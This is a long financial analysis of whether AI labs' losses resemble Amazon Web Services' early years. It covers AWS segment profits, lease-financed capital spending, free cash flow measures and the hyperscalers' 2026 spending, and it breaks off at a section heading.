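Doubts about the cloud services themselves grew that autumn. In November, BusinessWeek put Bezos on its cover with the headline "Jeff Bezos' Risky Bet". According to Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Expands its Infrastructure Ambitions* (2006), the magazine found that Wall Street wanted earnings, not plans for more capital expenditure. One analyst told BusinessWeek that investments like AWS were "probably more of a distraction than anything else", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ten years on, Jeff Bezos' 'risky bet' on Amazon Web Services* (2016), published when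 AWS was worth tens of billions of dollars. HeraldNet's *Amazon exec sees sweeping changes* (2006) called Amazon "not an obvious candidate" to take on Google and Microsoft. Malik noted that on-demand computing had already seen many false starts.

The most thoughtful sceptic was Daniel Golding of Tier 1 Research, interviewed in *Amazon at Your Service* (Cone, 2007). He predicted that pay-as-you-go computing would spread through the whole industry and make long-term hosting contracts obsolete. But he doubted that Amazon would win, because large companies might not trust a retailer with their core systems and bigger rivals would enter the market. The technology spread as he predicted, and Amazon won the market despite his doubts. AI could follow the pattern he expected, with models changing the economy while the firms that pay to develop them earn little.

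Doubts about Amazon's spending persisted for years. In July 2014 two analysts told clients they could see no end to it, and one of them moved "to the sidelines", according to Fortune's *Wall Street frowns on Amazon's high-spending ways* (2014). But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz defended the company in *Why Amazon Has No Profits (And Why It Works)*, arguing that its overall figures hid large differences between its businesses. Amazon's shares rose 15% in April 2015, when it first reported AWS's results separately. Even Dave Schappell, an early AWS product manager, had assumed for years that Amazon was losing billions on AWS, he told GeekWire.

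Bezos framed a copy of the BusinessWeek cover. In 2022 he posted a picture of it and pointed out that the bet Wall Street disliked was AWS, as Natarajan reported for the news agency IANS. The story helps an investor only if others are still doubtful. Doubts drove Amazon's share price down in 2006, but in November 2026 buyers paid about 22 times annual revenue for Anthropic, so the price already includes much of the success that the comparison implies.

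### Who makes the comparison now, and who rejects it

Jassy makes the comparison as a cloud builder. In the same letter, he wrote that AWS had a revenue run-rate of $58 million three years after its launch, while its AI business passed $15 billion three years into the AI boom, nearly 260 times as much. Demand grew much faster this time, though not necessarily more profitably. The AI business also started inside a large cloud company with existing customers, an advantage the original AWS lacked.

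Defenders of the labs usually make the argument more loosely. In *Bad Analogies*, Packy McCormick, who writes the newsletter Not Boring, describes an online exchange in which one person said that none of OpenAI's businesses made money and another replied that you could have said the same about Amazon. McCormick thinks what matters is what the losses buy, and he points out that people also compared the office-rental company WeWork to Amazon when it was losing a lot of money. He had worked in the same industry and bid against WeWork for buildings, and he could not find any plausible revenue that would make some of its leases profitable. WeWork went bankrupt in 2023.

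McCormick sees two differences between Amazon and the labs. Amazon had high fixed costs, so each new customer made the others cheaper to serve, whereas a lab pays for compute every time someone uses its model. Amazon's many competitors also didn't share its strategy, so it ended up with a network that none of them could match, but the labs are all buying more compute to train better models. McCormick doesn't conclude that the labs are bad businesses, and he admits that their margins are improving.

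His point about costs now looks weaker than his point about rivals. Anthropic's margins have risen, and its advance commitments make much of its compute a fixed cost too. But AWS went unusually long without a major competitor. Microsoft did not announce its cloud platform until October 2008, more than two years after S3 opened, and Google did not offer raw computing to match EC2 until 2012. By contrast, several AI labs already sell models of similar quality.

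*The $635 Billion Question* (2026), an issue of a corporate finance newsletter, rejects the comparison even for the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. It argues that AWS expanded gradually as demand appeared, whereas Amazon's $200 billion for 2026 alone probably exceeds everything AWS invested in its first decade. Four or five large companies are now building at once, and the newsletter estimates that direct AI services and sales of computing to the labs brought in only 9% to 10% of what the hyperscalers spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. It also says that Amazon funded AWS from its own cash flow, whereas $108 billion of debt was raised for the AI build-out in 2025. This overstates the difference, because Amazon's many finance leases were also borrowing.

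Around 2008, John Rossman, then an Amazon executive, doubted that big companies would ever rent computing from AWS. He now supports Amazon's AI spending, but he told GeekWire that AI models are a commodity because they keep overtaking each other, and that the value lies in the chips, servers, data centres and power they run on. If he is right, Amazon's AI spending could pay off as its cloud spending did, even if OpenAI's and Anthropic's does not.

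## Did Amazon Web Services lose money for years before it paid?

In a common version of the cloud comparison, AWS lost money for seven years before it became profitable. *Why Amazon Ran AWS at a Loss for Seven Years Before Profitability* (Wondrasek, 2025), a post on a software company's blog, argues that Amazon "deliberately bled money" on AWS from 2006 and had its first positive operating margin there in 2013. If that were right, the labs' losses would have a famous precedent.

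Amazon has never published AWS's profit for any year before 2013, when AWS had operating income of $673 million on sales of $3.1 billion. The claim that AWS lost money for years probably comes from mistaking the first year Amazon disclosed for the first year AWS made money.

Wondrasek gives no source for the losses, and the post's revenue figures for 2009 to 2013 do not match Amazon's own. Wondrasek puts AWS's 2013 revenue at $5 billion to $7 billion, about twice the real figure. For 2011 and 2012, the post has revenue approaching $3 billion to $5 billion, but the entire line of Amazon's accounts that included AWS was only about $1.6 billion and $2.5 billion. For 2009 and 2010, it lists $1 billion to $2 billion, although Jassy put AWS's run-rate at $58 million three years after launch.

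The seven-year figure for AWS's losses may come from Amazon's (2018) results announcement, in which Bezos credited AWS with a "seven-year head start" over like-minded competitors. He meant the time rivals took to respond, not a period of losses. Wondrasek uses seven years for both the losses and the head start.

### The line called "Other"

Until April 2015 Amazon divided its business into two segments, North America and International, and reported sales and profit separately for each. Amazon explained in its annual report for 2014 that its segments followed the results its chief executive reviewed, as US rules allow. Those results were organised by geography, so AWS did not need its own segment, and all of its sales counted as North American.

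Amazon also split its sales by type of product into media, electronics and general merchandise, and "Other", which covered AWS, advertising and credit card agreements. "Other" came to $2.5 billion in 2012, $3.9 billion in 2013 and $5.6 billion in 2014. Amazon stated that no single product or service brought in more than 10% of its sales, and AWS brought in 5% in 2014.

AWS contributed far more to Amazon's profit than to its sales, earning 34% of the combined profit of Amazon's segments in 2013, according to figures released later. US accounting rules require a company to report a unit separately if it accounts for at least 10% of sales or profit, but only if the chief executive already reviews that unit separately.

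Analysts could estimate AWS's sales from the "Other" line. In November 2013 Colin Sebastian of the investment bank Baird put them at $3 billion a year and growing by nearly 50% (Greene, 2013, *Andy Jassy steers fast-growing Web unit for Amazon*). Amazon later reported sales of $3.1 billion for 2013 and growth of 49% in 2014. Profit was much harder to estimate, because Amazon recorded AWS's costs under "technology and content", along with the cost of running its own websites. When the results came out, the revenue matched what many analysts expected but the profit surprised them, according to BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Finally Reveals The Size Of Its Massive Cloud Computing Business*. Outsiders later estimated Anthropic's revenue well and its costs badly too.

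Amazon announced in January 2015 that it expected to report AWS as a separate segment. The technology analyst Evans, in *Amazon's profits, AWS and advertising*, attributes the change to reporting regulations, while Amazon said it reflected a change in how the company evaluated its own performance. Both can be true, because a change in what the chief executive reviews triggers the rule. In April, Amazon (2015) published AWS's results for the first quarter and for 2013 and 2014. The published results start in 2013 because of when Amazon changed its segments, so the starting year is not evidence about AWS's results in 2012.

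Amazon's shares jumped the next day only partly because of AWS, since Amazon had also forecast a much better second quarter than most analysts expected (CFO, 2015).

### AWS's results from 2013 to 2018

The table gives AWS's sales and two versions of its operating income, in billions of dollars. Amazon at first left stock-based pay out of its segment results. In April 2016 it began to include this pay and restated its results for 2014 and 2015, but not 2013 (Amazon, 2016). The figures for 2016 to 2018 come from Amazon's *2018 Annual Report*.

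| Year | Sales | Operating income before share pay | Operating income after share pay | Margin after share pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.11 | 0.67 | Not published | – |
| 2014 | 4.64 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 10% |
| 2015 | 7.88 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 19% |
| 2016 | 12.22 | – | 3.11 | 25% |
| 2017 | 17.46 | – | 4.33 | 25% |
| 2018 | 25.66 | – | 7.30 | 28% |

For 2014 the restatement works out as

$660 million − $202 million = $458 million.

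The $202 million is AWS's share of Amazon's stock-based compensation and of a smaller item, mostly the write-off of intangible assets. AWS bore 12.4% of Amazon's total for the two in 2014. If it had borne the same share in 2013, its operating income after these costs would have been about $520 million, or 17% of sales.

The figures Amazon first published are therefore comparable to Anthropic's adjusted operating income, and the restated ones to ordinary operating income. The difference matters when comparing the two companies, because counting share pay removes almost a third of AWS's 2014 profit, though it doesn't turn any published year into a loss. In 2014, its worst year in the table, AWS kept about 10 cents of each dollar of sales, whereas OpenAI spent about $2.60 for each dollar it earned in 2025.

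AWS's profit also depends on how Amazon divides shared costs. Amazon's shops and AWS's customers use the same infrastructure, and Amazon assigns most of the cost of that infrastructure to AWS, based on use. When Amazon created the AWS segment, it also changed some other allocations, and the International segment's loss for 2014 shrank from $297 million to $144 million without any change in the business. An adjustment of that size could move AWS's margin by a few percentage points in a year like 2014, but it could not have produced the billions AWS earned later.

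### Amazon's total, its shops and its cloud

People who believed that AWS lost money often inferred this from Amazon's overall results. Evans (2014) observed in *Why Amazon Has No Profits* that Amazon had yet to report a meaningful profit almost 20 years after it launched. In 2014, Amazon made $178 million of operating income on $89 billion of sales and had a net loss of $241 million. The table breaks down Amazon's operating income after share-based pay, in millions of dollars.

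| Year | AWS | North America (without AWS) | International (without AWS) | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 458 | 360 | −640 | 178 |
| 2015 | 1,507 | 1,425 | −699 | 2,233 |
| 2016 | 3,108 | 2,361 | −1,283 | 4,186 |
| 2017 | 4,331 | 2,837 | −3,062 | 4,106 |
| 2018 | 7,296 | 7,267 | −2,142 | 12,421 |

AWS and Amazon's North America business made money in every year of the table, while the International segment lost money in every year. Amazon's total operating income in 2014 was small after those International losses and about $170 million of charges on the Fire phone, a smartphone that failed. The charges were almost as large as that year's operating income.

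Amazon's shops, counted as its North America and International segments together, lost $280 million in 2014 and $225 million in 2017 but made a profit in 2015, 2016 and 2018. By the middle of 2019, Amazon without AWS had been profitable for seven quarters in a row, according to GeekWire. AWS still supplied most of Amazon's operating income from 2014 to 2018. A loss for Amazon as a whole does not mean that AWS lost money too.

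AWS's low prices also misled people. Evans recalls that many presumed Amazon sold the services at a loss, and *Amazon Web Services Forges Ahead Like There Is No Competition* (Darrow, 2016) describes a widespread belief that AWS was a loss leader for the rest of the company. In his letter in the 2014 annual report, Bezos explained how low prices can be profitable. He wrote that companies running their own data centres almost always use less than 20% of the capacity, whereas AWS pools many customers whose busy hours differ.

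Suppose a server costs $1 an hour to own and run, whether or not anyone uses it. A company that uses it 20% of the time pays $5 for each hour of use. Now suppose AWS can rent out the same server 60% of the time by pooling demand from many customers. Each hour of use then costs AWS about $1.67. AWS could charge $2.50, half what the company was paying, and still keep a third of the price after covering the cost of the server.

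### Profit lowered by choice

A profitable business can report less profit than it otherwise would if it reinvests its income in future growth. Amazon did this in AWS by cutting prices, adding services and opening regions (groups of data centres in new parts of the world), each of which affects the accounts differently.

A price cut reduces revenue at once, while the cost of serving existing customers stays the same. If AWS had charged 5% less throughout 2014 for the same usage, it would have lost about $230 million of revenue, more than a third of that year's profit before stock-based compensation. Amazon hoped that lower prices would eventually bring in enough extra usage to make up for the lost revenue. In the last quarter of 2014, usage was about 90% higher than a year earlier and revenue was 47% higher, so revenue per unit of usage fell roughly 23%. Amazon does not define "usage", so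 some of that drop may reflect a shift towards cheaper services.

The main cost of a new service is engineers' pay, most of which Amazon deducts from profit in the year it pays it. AWS released nearly 160 new features and services in 2012, 280 in 2013 and 516 in 2014. A new region adds rent, power, staff and depreciation costs from the day it opens, when it has few customers. Depreciation spreads the cost of building over several years, so heavy building reduces cash sooner than it reduces profit.

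These choices show up in the quarterly results for 2014. Between the first quarter and the second, AWS's sales fell from $1,050 million to $1,005 million and its running costs rose from $805 million to $928 million. Operating income before stock-based compensation dropped from $245 million to $77 million, and the margin from 23% to 8%. According to Amazon's annual report, AWS price changes held back sales growth that year, and they probably explain why sales fell even though usage was growing so fast. But the rise in costs accounted for almost three-quarters of the drop in profit.

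The margin then recovered to 28.5% on the same measure by the last quarter of 2015, when sales were growing by 69% a year, faster than in 2014. AWS could evidently earn a high margin without giving up growth, at least by then.

This kind of reinvestment differs from the loss Wondrasek describes. It reduced a profit that AWS was already making, and the published figures show that AWS still made a profit every year from 2013 to 2018.

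### The years before 2013

For 2006 to 2012 there are only remarks from people close to AWS, and inferences from the accounts of the larger company.

AWS must have lost money at the beginning. GeekWire reports that Jassy held staff meetings for four or five engineers when AWS had no revenue. Dave Brown, who joined the EC2 team in 2007, recalled asking friends who already worked there about its revenue and hearing "tens of dollars every single day", which is less than one engineer costs. In November 2006, Bezos told Bloomberg News that AWS could become a meaningful and financially attractive business.

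The best inside testimony came about five years later, when Adam Selipsky, then a vice president at AWS, told Reuters he was "very happy with the economics of AWS". The reporter took him to mean that it was solidly profitable, according to International Business Times' *Amazon's Selipsky bullish on AWS profitability*. Selipsky had every reason to sound confident and gave no figures. But the article also describes Wall Street as divided over whether AWS made a great deal of money or merely broke even, which suggests that heavy losses were not the main worry.

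Dave Schappell, the early product manager, assumed losses in the billions, but he had left the team in 2004, before S3 opened, and the 2015 results shocked him. His assumption is evidence of how little even people who had helped plan the business knew about its finances.

Amazon's accounts for 2012 allow a rough test. The North America segment, which then included AWS, earned $1,592 million before share pay on sales of $34.8 billion. If AWS made up the same part of North America's "Other" line as it did in 2013, its sales were about $2.0 billion, which leaves $32.9 billion for the shops. For AWS to have lost money, the shops would have had to earn more than the whole $1,592 million, a margin above

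$1,592 million ÷ $32.9 billion ≈ 4.8%.

On the same measure, Amazon's North American business without AWS had a margin of 2.8% in 2013, 2.5% in 2014 and 4.3% in 2015. AWS could therefore have lost money in 2012 only if the rest of the North American business had an unusually good year. If AWS had lost $1 billion, the rest would have needed a margin of about 7.9%, so Schappell's claim of billions in losses is very hard to believe for that year.

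AWS's profit growth also suggests that it was already making money in 2012. If it had only broken even that year, it would have had to turn about 59 cents of every extra dollar of sales in 2013 into operating income. From 2014 to 2018, it never turned more than 37 cents into operating income in any year.

AWS was therefore probably profitable by 2012. Neither calculation is proof, because AWS's 2012 sales are an estimate, retail margins can move by a couple of points for unrelated reasons, and in 2015 Amazon slightly changed how it divided costs. The first test is also weaker for earlier years, when AWS was a smaller part of the segment and a modest loss would have been harder to detect. AWS began with a loss, as almost any new service does, and Amazon has not disclosed when it became profitable.

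### Could AWS have shown a profit whenever it liked?

Some people go further and argue that AWS could have reported a profit at almost any time, because its price cuts and hiring were voluntary. Yahoo Finance, quoted in CFO, took a similar view of Amazon as a whole, writing that every few years the company "eases up a bit" on investment and shows how profitable it can be. Bezos's letter gives this some support. He wrote that his team had examined AWS's returns because it needs a great deal of capital, and that "we like what we see when we do these analyses", but he did not include the analyses.

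The argument is strong from 2013 onwards, since AWS was reporting a profit even after its reinvestment. It fails for the first months, when no plausible price would have covered the engineers' pay. In the years between, the answer depends on costs that Amazon has never published. For example, a run-rate of $58 million would pay for 290 people at an assumed $200,000 each, before any servers. Whether AWS could have made a profit in 2009 depends on whether it had fewer people than that and what its servers cost.

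It is also unclear how voluntary the price cuts were. For several years AWS had little serious competition and could have charged more, but by 2015 Microsoft and Google had comparable services. Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, told Fortune (2015) that he did not think the market was "winner take all". Some customers might have left if AWS had kept its 2013 prices, so part of the profit it gave up by cutting prices may have been the cost of keeping them. A lab that cuts its prices because a rival has released a cheaper model is in the same position, and outsiders can't tell from its accounts how much of the cut was a choice.

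Even with an operating profit, AWS might not have generated enough cash to fund its own growth. Selipsky told Reuters only that AWS "can be" a strong source of free cash flow.

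## How much did AWS spend to build its cloud?

From 2013 to 2018, AWS had sales of $71.0 billion and added $35.4 billion of property and equipment, such as data centres and servers, or about 50 cents for every dollar of sales. Amazon paid for only about a fifth of that directly and acquired nearly all the rest on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Ordinary capital expenditure figures leave out leased equipment, so they badly understate what the cloud cost to build.

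### Additions and leases from 2013 to 2018

Amazon discloses the split in the notes to its annual accounts. Its *Segment Information* for 2015 covers 2013 to 2015, and its annual report for 2018 covers the next three years. The table uses "finance leases" for what US accounts called "capital leases" before 2019. Amazon's notes from those years use "finance leases" for a much smaller item, build-to-suit property, which a landlord constructs to the tenant's specification. That item added between $62 million and $245 million a year to AWS's total, and the table excludes it from both the lease column and the amounts Amazon paid directly. Dollar figures in the table are in billions.

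| Year | Sales | Additions to property and equipment | Of which on finance leases | Paid for directly | Ratio to sales without leases | Ratio to sales with leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.11 | 2.22 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 27% | 71% |
| 2014 | 4.64 | 4.30 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 27% | 92% |
| 2015 | 7.88 | 4.68 | 3.7 | 0.90 | 11% | 59% |
| 2016 | 12.22 | 5.19 | 4.0 | 1.12 | 9% | 42% |
| 2017 | 17.46 | 9.19 | 7.3 | 1.76 | 10% | 53% |
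| 2018 | 25.66 | 9.78 | 8.4 | 1.14 | 4% | 38% |

For 2018, the calculation without leases starts from total additions and subtracts both kinds of lease:

$9,783 million − $8,400 million − $245 million = $1,138 million

$1,138 million ÷ $25,655 million ≈ 4.4%.

With leases counted, it is simply

$9,783 million ÷ $25,655 million ≈ 38.1%.

The lower figure matches the 4% in BOND's chart of AWS spending, and the same calculation for 2013 gives the chart's 27%. BOND's numbers are therefore accurate, but they cover only the equipment Amazon did not lease.

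The ratio based on AWS's full $9.8 billion of property and equipment additions in 2018 describes the build-out better than the one based on $1.1 billion. At the end of 2017, AWS had $14.9 billion of property and equipment on its balance sheet after depreciation, and it recorded another $6.1 billion of depreciation in 2018. If it had added only $1.1 billion of equipment, the total would have fallen to about $9.9 billion. Instead it rose to $18.9 billion, close to what $9.8 billion of additions would produce.

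BOND's ratio fell to about a sixth of its 2013 level by 2018 for two reasons. AWS's total additions fell from 71% of sales to 38%, and the share of those additions that Amazon paid for directly fell from 38% to 12%. If that share had stayed at its 2013 level, the 2018 ratio would have been about 15% instead of 4%. Spending did fall relative to sales, but much less than the chart suggests, because the larger part of the drop came from a change in how Amazon financed its servers.

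AWS's additions also never fell in these years. They were more than four times as large in 2018 as in 2013, while sales were eight times as large. Most of the improvement in the ratio of additions to sales came in 2015 and 2016, when additions grew by about 10% a year and sales grew by 70% and 55%. Those two years fit well with BOND's explanation that upfront investment slowed while revenue grew. In 2017, additions jumped 77% and the ratio rose again.

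Leasing did not make AWS's operating income look better in the same way, because Amazon still had to depreciate the leased servers. *Property and Equipment*, a note to Amazon's 2015 accounts, reports $2.7 billion of depreciation that year on equipment under these leases, more than half of the company's total. Operating income excludes only the interest on the leases. Amazon paid $153 million of interest on all its leases in 2015, too little to make much difference to AWS's profits.

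### The second rise in spending

The financing changed again after 2018. The table below continues the two ratios. The figures for 2019 to 2022 come from SecDiver (2025), a website that tabulates company filings, and those for later years come from Amazon's *Segment Information* for 2025.

| Year | Additions | Of which on finance leases | Ratio to sales without leases | Ratio to sales with leases |
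|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $13.1bn | $10.6bn | 7% | 37% |
| 2020 | $16.5bn | $7.7bn | 19% | 36% |
| 2021 | $22.1bn | $3.5bn | 30% | 35% |
| 2022 | $27.8bn | $0.3bn | 34% | 35% |
| 2023 | $24.8bn | $0.1bn | 27% | 27% |
| 2024 | $53.3bn | $0.2bn | 49% | 50% |
| 2025 | $96.5bn | $1.9bn | 73% | 75% |

Without leases, AWS's spending appears to have risen from 4% of sales in 2018 to 34% in 2022. In its chart, BOND presents this rise as the start of the AI build-out. With leases included, spending fell from 38% to 35% of sales over the same period. AWS kept building at roughly the same pace relative to its sales, while Amazon went from leasing most of its new servers to buying nearly all of them. From 2020 to 2023, AWS's sales doubled while its annual additions grew by only half. AWS may well have spent a larger share of its budget on AI hardware in those years, but its total spending did not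 surge until 2024, when additions more than doubled.

Counting leases barely changes the 2024 ratio, which is 49.3% without them and 49.5% with them, because Amazon leased so little by then. But it greatly changes how 2024 compares with earlier years. On BOND's chart, the 2024 figure is nearly twice the 2013 one, which makes the AI build-out look much heavier than the first cloud build-out. With leases counted, AWS spent 71% of its sales in 2013 and 92% in 2014, so the first build-out was heavier relative to the size of the business. Even in 2025, the ratio was 75%, lower than in 2014.

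AWS's record supports the argument that heavy spending early in a boom is normal, but not the idea that spending soon falls to almost nothing. In thirteen years, AWS never spent less than 27% of its revenue on equipment. A company that follows the same pattern would still spend at least a quarter of its revenue on equipment, and usually more than a third, long after its early years.

### Three versions of Amazon's free cash flow

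The same leases distorted the cash figures for Amazon as a whole. Amazon reported acquiring $4.0 billion of property and equipment on these leases in 2014, up from $1.9 billion in 2013 and $802 million in 2012. It attributed the increases mainly to technology infrastructure for AWS. Free cash flow fell only from $2.0 billion in 2013 to $1.9 billion in 2014, even though the property and equipment Amazon acquired on these leases more than doubled.

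From April 2015, the month it first published AWS's results, Amazon added two stricter measures to its earnings releases. Executives told investors that these gave "additional perspective" on buying equipment with cash and through leases, according to a transcript of the call (Amazon (2015)). For 2014, as Amazon set out in its results for the following year, ordinary free cash flow was

$6,842 million − $4,893 million = $1,949 million.

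The next measure also subtracts the debt Amazon repaid on its leases during the year, $1,285 million on the main kind and $135 million on the smaller kind:

$1,949 million − $1,285 million − $135 million = $529 million.

The strictest treats the main kind of leased equipment as if Amazon had bought it for cash on the day it arrived. It still subtracts the repayments on the smaller kind:

$1,949 million − $4,008 million − $135 million = −$2,194 million.

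Amazon had a surplus of almost $2 billion or a shortfall of more than $2 billion in 2014, depending on the measure. The equivalent figures for 2015, 2016 and 2017 come from its results announcements for those years.

| Year | Ordinary free cash flow | After lease repayments | Counting leased equipment as purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.9bn | $0.5bn | −$2.2bn |
| 2015 | $7.3bn | $4.7bn | $2.5bn |
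| 2016 | $9.7bn | $5.7bn | $3.9bn |
| 2017 | $8.4bn | $3.4bn | −$1.5bn |

Amazon later raised all three figures for 2016 by about $0.8 billion, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

The middle column shows the money Amazon had left after paying its suppliers and leasing companies. When leasing is growing, repayments lag behind the new equipment, so this column looks better than it will once leasing growth slows. Amazon's lease repayments rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to about $5.0 billion in 2017 as earlier leases came due. The last column avoids the delay and is the best one for comparing Amazon with a company that buys its servers. Amazon cautions that this measure treats leased assets as cash purchases, "which is not the case".

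Leasing servers instead of buying them mostly changed where Amazon's borrowing appeared in its accounts. In December 2014 Amazon borrowed $6.0 billion by selling bonds. If it had spent $4.0 billion of that on the servers it leased, it would have owned the same machines and owed a similar amount, but its ordinary free cash flow would have been about −$2.1 billion.

Amazon's reported capital expenditure greatly understates the AWS build-out. It fell from $4.9 billion in 2014 to $4.6 billion in 2015, but AWS alone added $4.7 billion of property and equipment that year. On its January 2016 results call, Amazon told investors that capital expenditure excluded leased equipment, and that most of its spending on technology infrastructure was to support AWS.

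The corporate finance newsletter that rejects the cloud comparison claims that Amazon funded AWS out of its own cash flow. Amazon's strictest cash flow measure adds up to a surplus of about $2.7 billion over the four years, so the company as a whole could have paid cash for its equipment over that period, although it would have needed outside money in 2014 and 2017. The newsletter is therefore roughly right that Amazon could have funded AWS this way, but wrong that it did.

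### Did AWS pay its own way?

Amazon does not publish a cash flow for AWS, but its notes contain enough for an estimate. The estimate adds depreciation, which uses no cash, back to operating income and subtracts the full value of new equipment:

operating income + depreciation − additions = pre-tax cash result.

For 2018 that gives $7.30 billion + $6.10 billion − $9.78 billion ≈ $3.6 billion. The table applies the same method to each year, in billions of dollars. Depreciation for 2013 to 2015 comes from Amazon's *Segment Information*. Operating income is after share pay. For 2013, it is the previous section's estimate of about $520 million, because Amazon published only a figure before share pay. The last column excludes the cost of leased equipment, as ordinary free cash flow does.

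| Year | Operating income | Depreciation | Additions | Cash result | Cash result ignoring leased equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.52 (estimate) | 0.96 | 2.22 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2014 | 0.46 | 1.67 | 4.30 | −2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2015 | 1.51 | 2.58 | 4.68 | −0.6 | 3.2 |
| 2016 | 3.11 | 3.46 | 5.19 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 2017 | 4.33 | 4.52 | 9.19 | −0.3 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 7.30 | 6.10 | 9.78 | 3.6 | 12.3 |

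AWS made an operating profit in each of these six years, but in four of them it did not bring in enough cash to cover its new equipment, so it needed outside money. Its cumulative shortfall since the start of 2013 reached about $3.5 billion at the end of 2015, and it did not recover the whole amount until 2018. These sums were small next to Amazon's resources, which included $17.4 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2014.

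Leasing companies supplied much of that outside money, which spread the cost over time. If AWS accounted for three-quarters of Amazon's repayments on these leases, as it did of new leases in 2014, it repaid about $1.0 billion that year and $1.8 billion in 2015. After those repayments and the equipment Amazon paid for directly, AWS would have been close to break-even in 2014 and about $1.3 billion ahead in 2015. In cash terms, AWS may have supported itself from 2014 onwards, while building up debts to the leasing companies.

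Most of the estimate's weaknesses make AWS look better than it was. The estimate leaves out tax and the interest on leases. It also leaves out spending on Amazon's offices and other corporate property, which was about $2 billion in 2018. AWS's depreciation includes a share of that property, so adding back the depreciation without subtracting the spending inflates the result a little. However, the estimate also treats share pay as if it were cash, which makes AWS look worse. Adding back share pay and the small item that Amazon combines with it would improve the 2014 result by $0.2 billion and the 2015 result by about $0.4 billion.

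Unpaid bills matter more. Amazon records a sale when it provides the service, but the customer may pay weeks later. AWS's assets other than property and equipment, which are mainly customers' unpaid bills, rose from $3.8 billion to $7.5 billion during 2018. That increase is as large as the estimated $3.6 billion surplus for the year. Some customers pay in advance, and AWS owes money to its own suppliers, but Amazon does not report either amount for AWS alone. The surplus estimate could therefore be much too high.

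Finally, Amazon divides the cost of new shared equipment between AWS and its shops in the same way as running costs, so the split affects both this estimate and AWS's profit. AWS records no revenue from the shops, so the split affects its costs but not its sales. Outsiders cannot check the split. The true cash result was better than the estimate if Amazon assigned too much of the shared equipment to AWS, and worse if it assigned too little.

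### Why sharing servers saves equipment

Pooling customers was also why Bezos expected this equipment to earn a good return. In his letter for 2014, he conceded that AWS is "capital intensive" but argued that it needs far less capital than private data centres, which almost always use less than 20% of their capacity.

Suppose a company needs 20 servers on average but 100 at its busiest. It has to own 100, so it uses 20% of them, and the other 80 are a safety margin. If n such companies share servers and their busy hours are unrelated, their average need is 20n. Their safety margin grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of n, because one company's peak often falls in another's quiet period. The pool needs about 20n + 80√n servers, so the share in use is

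20n ÷ (20n + 80√n) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4/√n).

Server utilization is 20% for one company, 71% for a pool of 100 companies, and 96% for a pool of 10,000. The pool of 100 does the same work with fewer than a third of the servers the companies would need separately.

The assumption that busy hours are unrelated is weak, because offices in one country work at the same times and shops all get busy before Christmas. If the correlation between any two customers' demand is only 0.1, the share of capacity in use levels off at about 44%, however many customers join. That is still more than twice the share in a private data centre, but most of the gain comes from the first few dozen customers. Amazon can improve on this by attracting customers who are busy at different times and by selling off-peak capacity. In January 2016, for example, AWS began letting customers reserve servers for set hours of the day, week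 or month.

Bezos gave no figure for AWS's own use of its servers and no source for the 20%. Amazon's accounts offer indirect support. AWS's sales per dollar of property and equipment rose from 77 cents in 2014 to $1.36 in 2018, using the year-end book values in *Segment Information*, even though AWS was cutting its prices. Busier servers would explain this, but so would cheaper hardware, older equipment with a lower book value, and customers buying more of the database and other software services that AWS runs on the same machines.

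## Where does the comparison between AI labs and AWS hold, and where does it fail?

AWS earned its profits on machines that Amazon owned or leased, and it had the backing of a large parent company and few serious rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on other companies' machines, raise money from outside investors and face competitors that catch up within months. In most respects, the hyperscalers of 2026 resemble the early AWS more closely than the labs do.

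### Who owns the machines

AWS rented out its own computing capacity, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from other companies. When AWS's growth in equipment spending slowed in 2015 and 2016, its accounts improved. If AI spending slows in the same way, the accounts of the companies that own the data centres will improve first. So on ownership, the comparison holds for the labs' suppliers but fails for the two standalone labs.

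Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect more than $700 billion in capital expenditure in 2026 (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Amazon plans $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet expects about $200 billion, rising to $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). If AWS accounts for four-fifths of Amazon's total, it will spend nearly as much on equipment as its run-rate revenue of $184 billion, much as it did in 2014.

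Amazon no longer covers this spending from its own operations. In the year to September 2026, according to Amazon's (2026) third-quarter results, it generated $168.3 billion of operating cash and had free cash flow of −$42.4 billion, so its net spending on property and equipment was

$168.3 billion + $42.4 billion = $210.7 billion,

or $1.25 for each dollar that came in. That sounds alarming, but on the strictest measure for 2014, which counts leased servers as purchases, Amazon spent $1.32 for each dollar. Amazon has therefore been through a squeeze of this relative size before, as Jassy says. The last one eased within a year, though. This time Jassy expects spending to rise significantly again in 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the results call.

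Alphabet is in a similar position. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft still has positive free cash flow.

The cloud businesses themselves are very profitable. AWS made $17.8 billion of operating income on $46.0 billion of sales in the quarter, a margin of 39%, compared with a high of 28% between 2013 and 2018. Google Cloud's margin was 36%. Depreciation will put pressure on both margins, because it starts only when equipment goes into use, and much of what these companies bought in 2026 is not yet in use. Even so, it is fair to describe AWS in 2014, and both AWS and Google Cloud now, as profitable businesses that consume cash because they are buying next year's capacity.

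Some labs own machines or belong to companies that do. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI have parents that build data centres, and Anthropic has begun to buy chips for data centres that others will run. Owning machines makes a lab's accounts look more like AWS's, with large capital expenditure followed by years of depreciation. It also means the lab bears the loss if the chips lose value. Even companies that build data centres rent capacity when they don't have enough, as Meta did when it signed a new agreement with AWS during the third quarter.

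### How much of the order book comes from the labs

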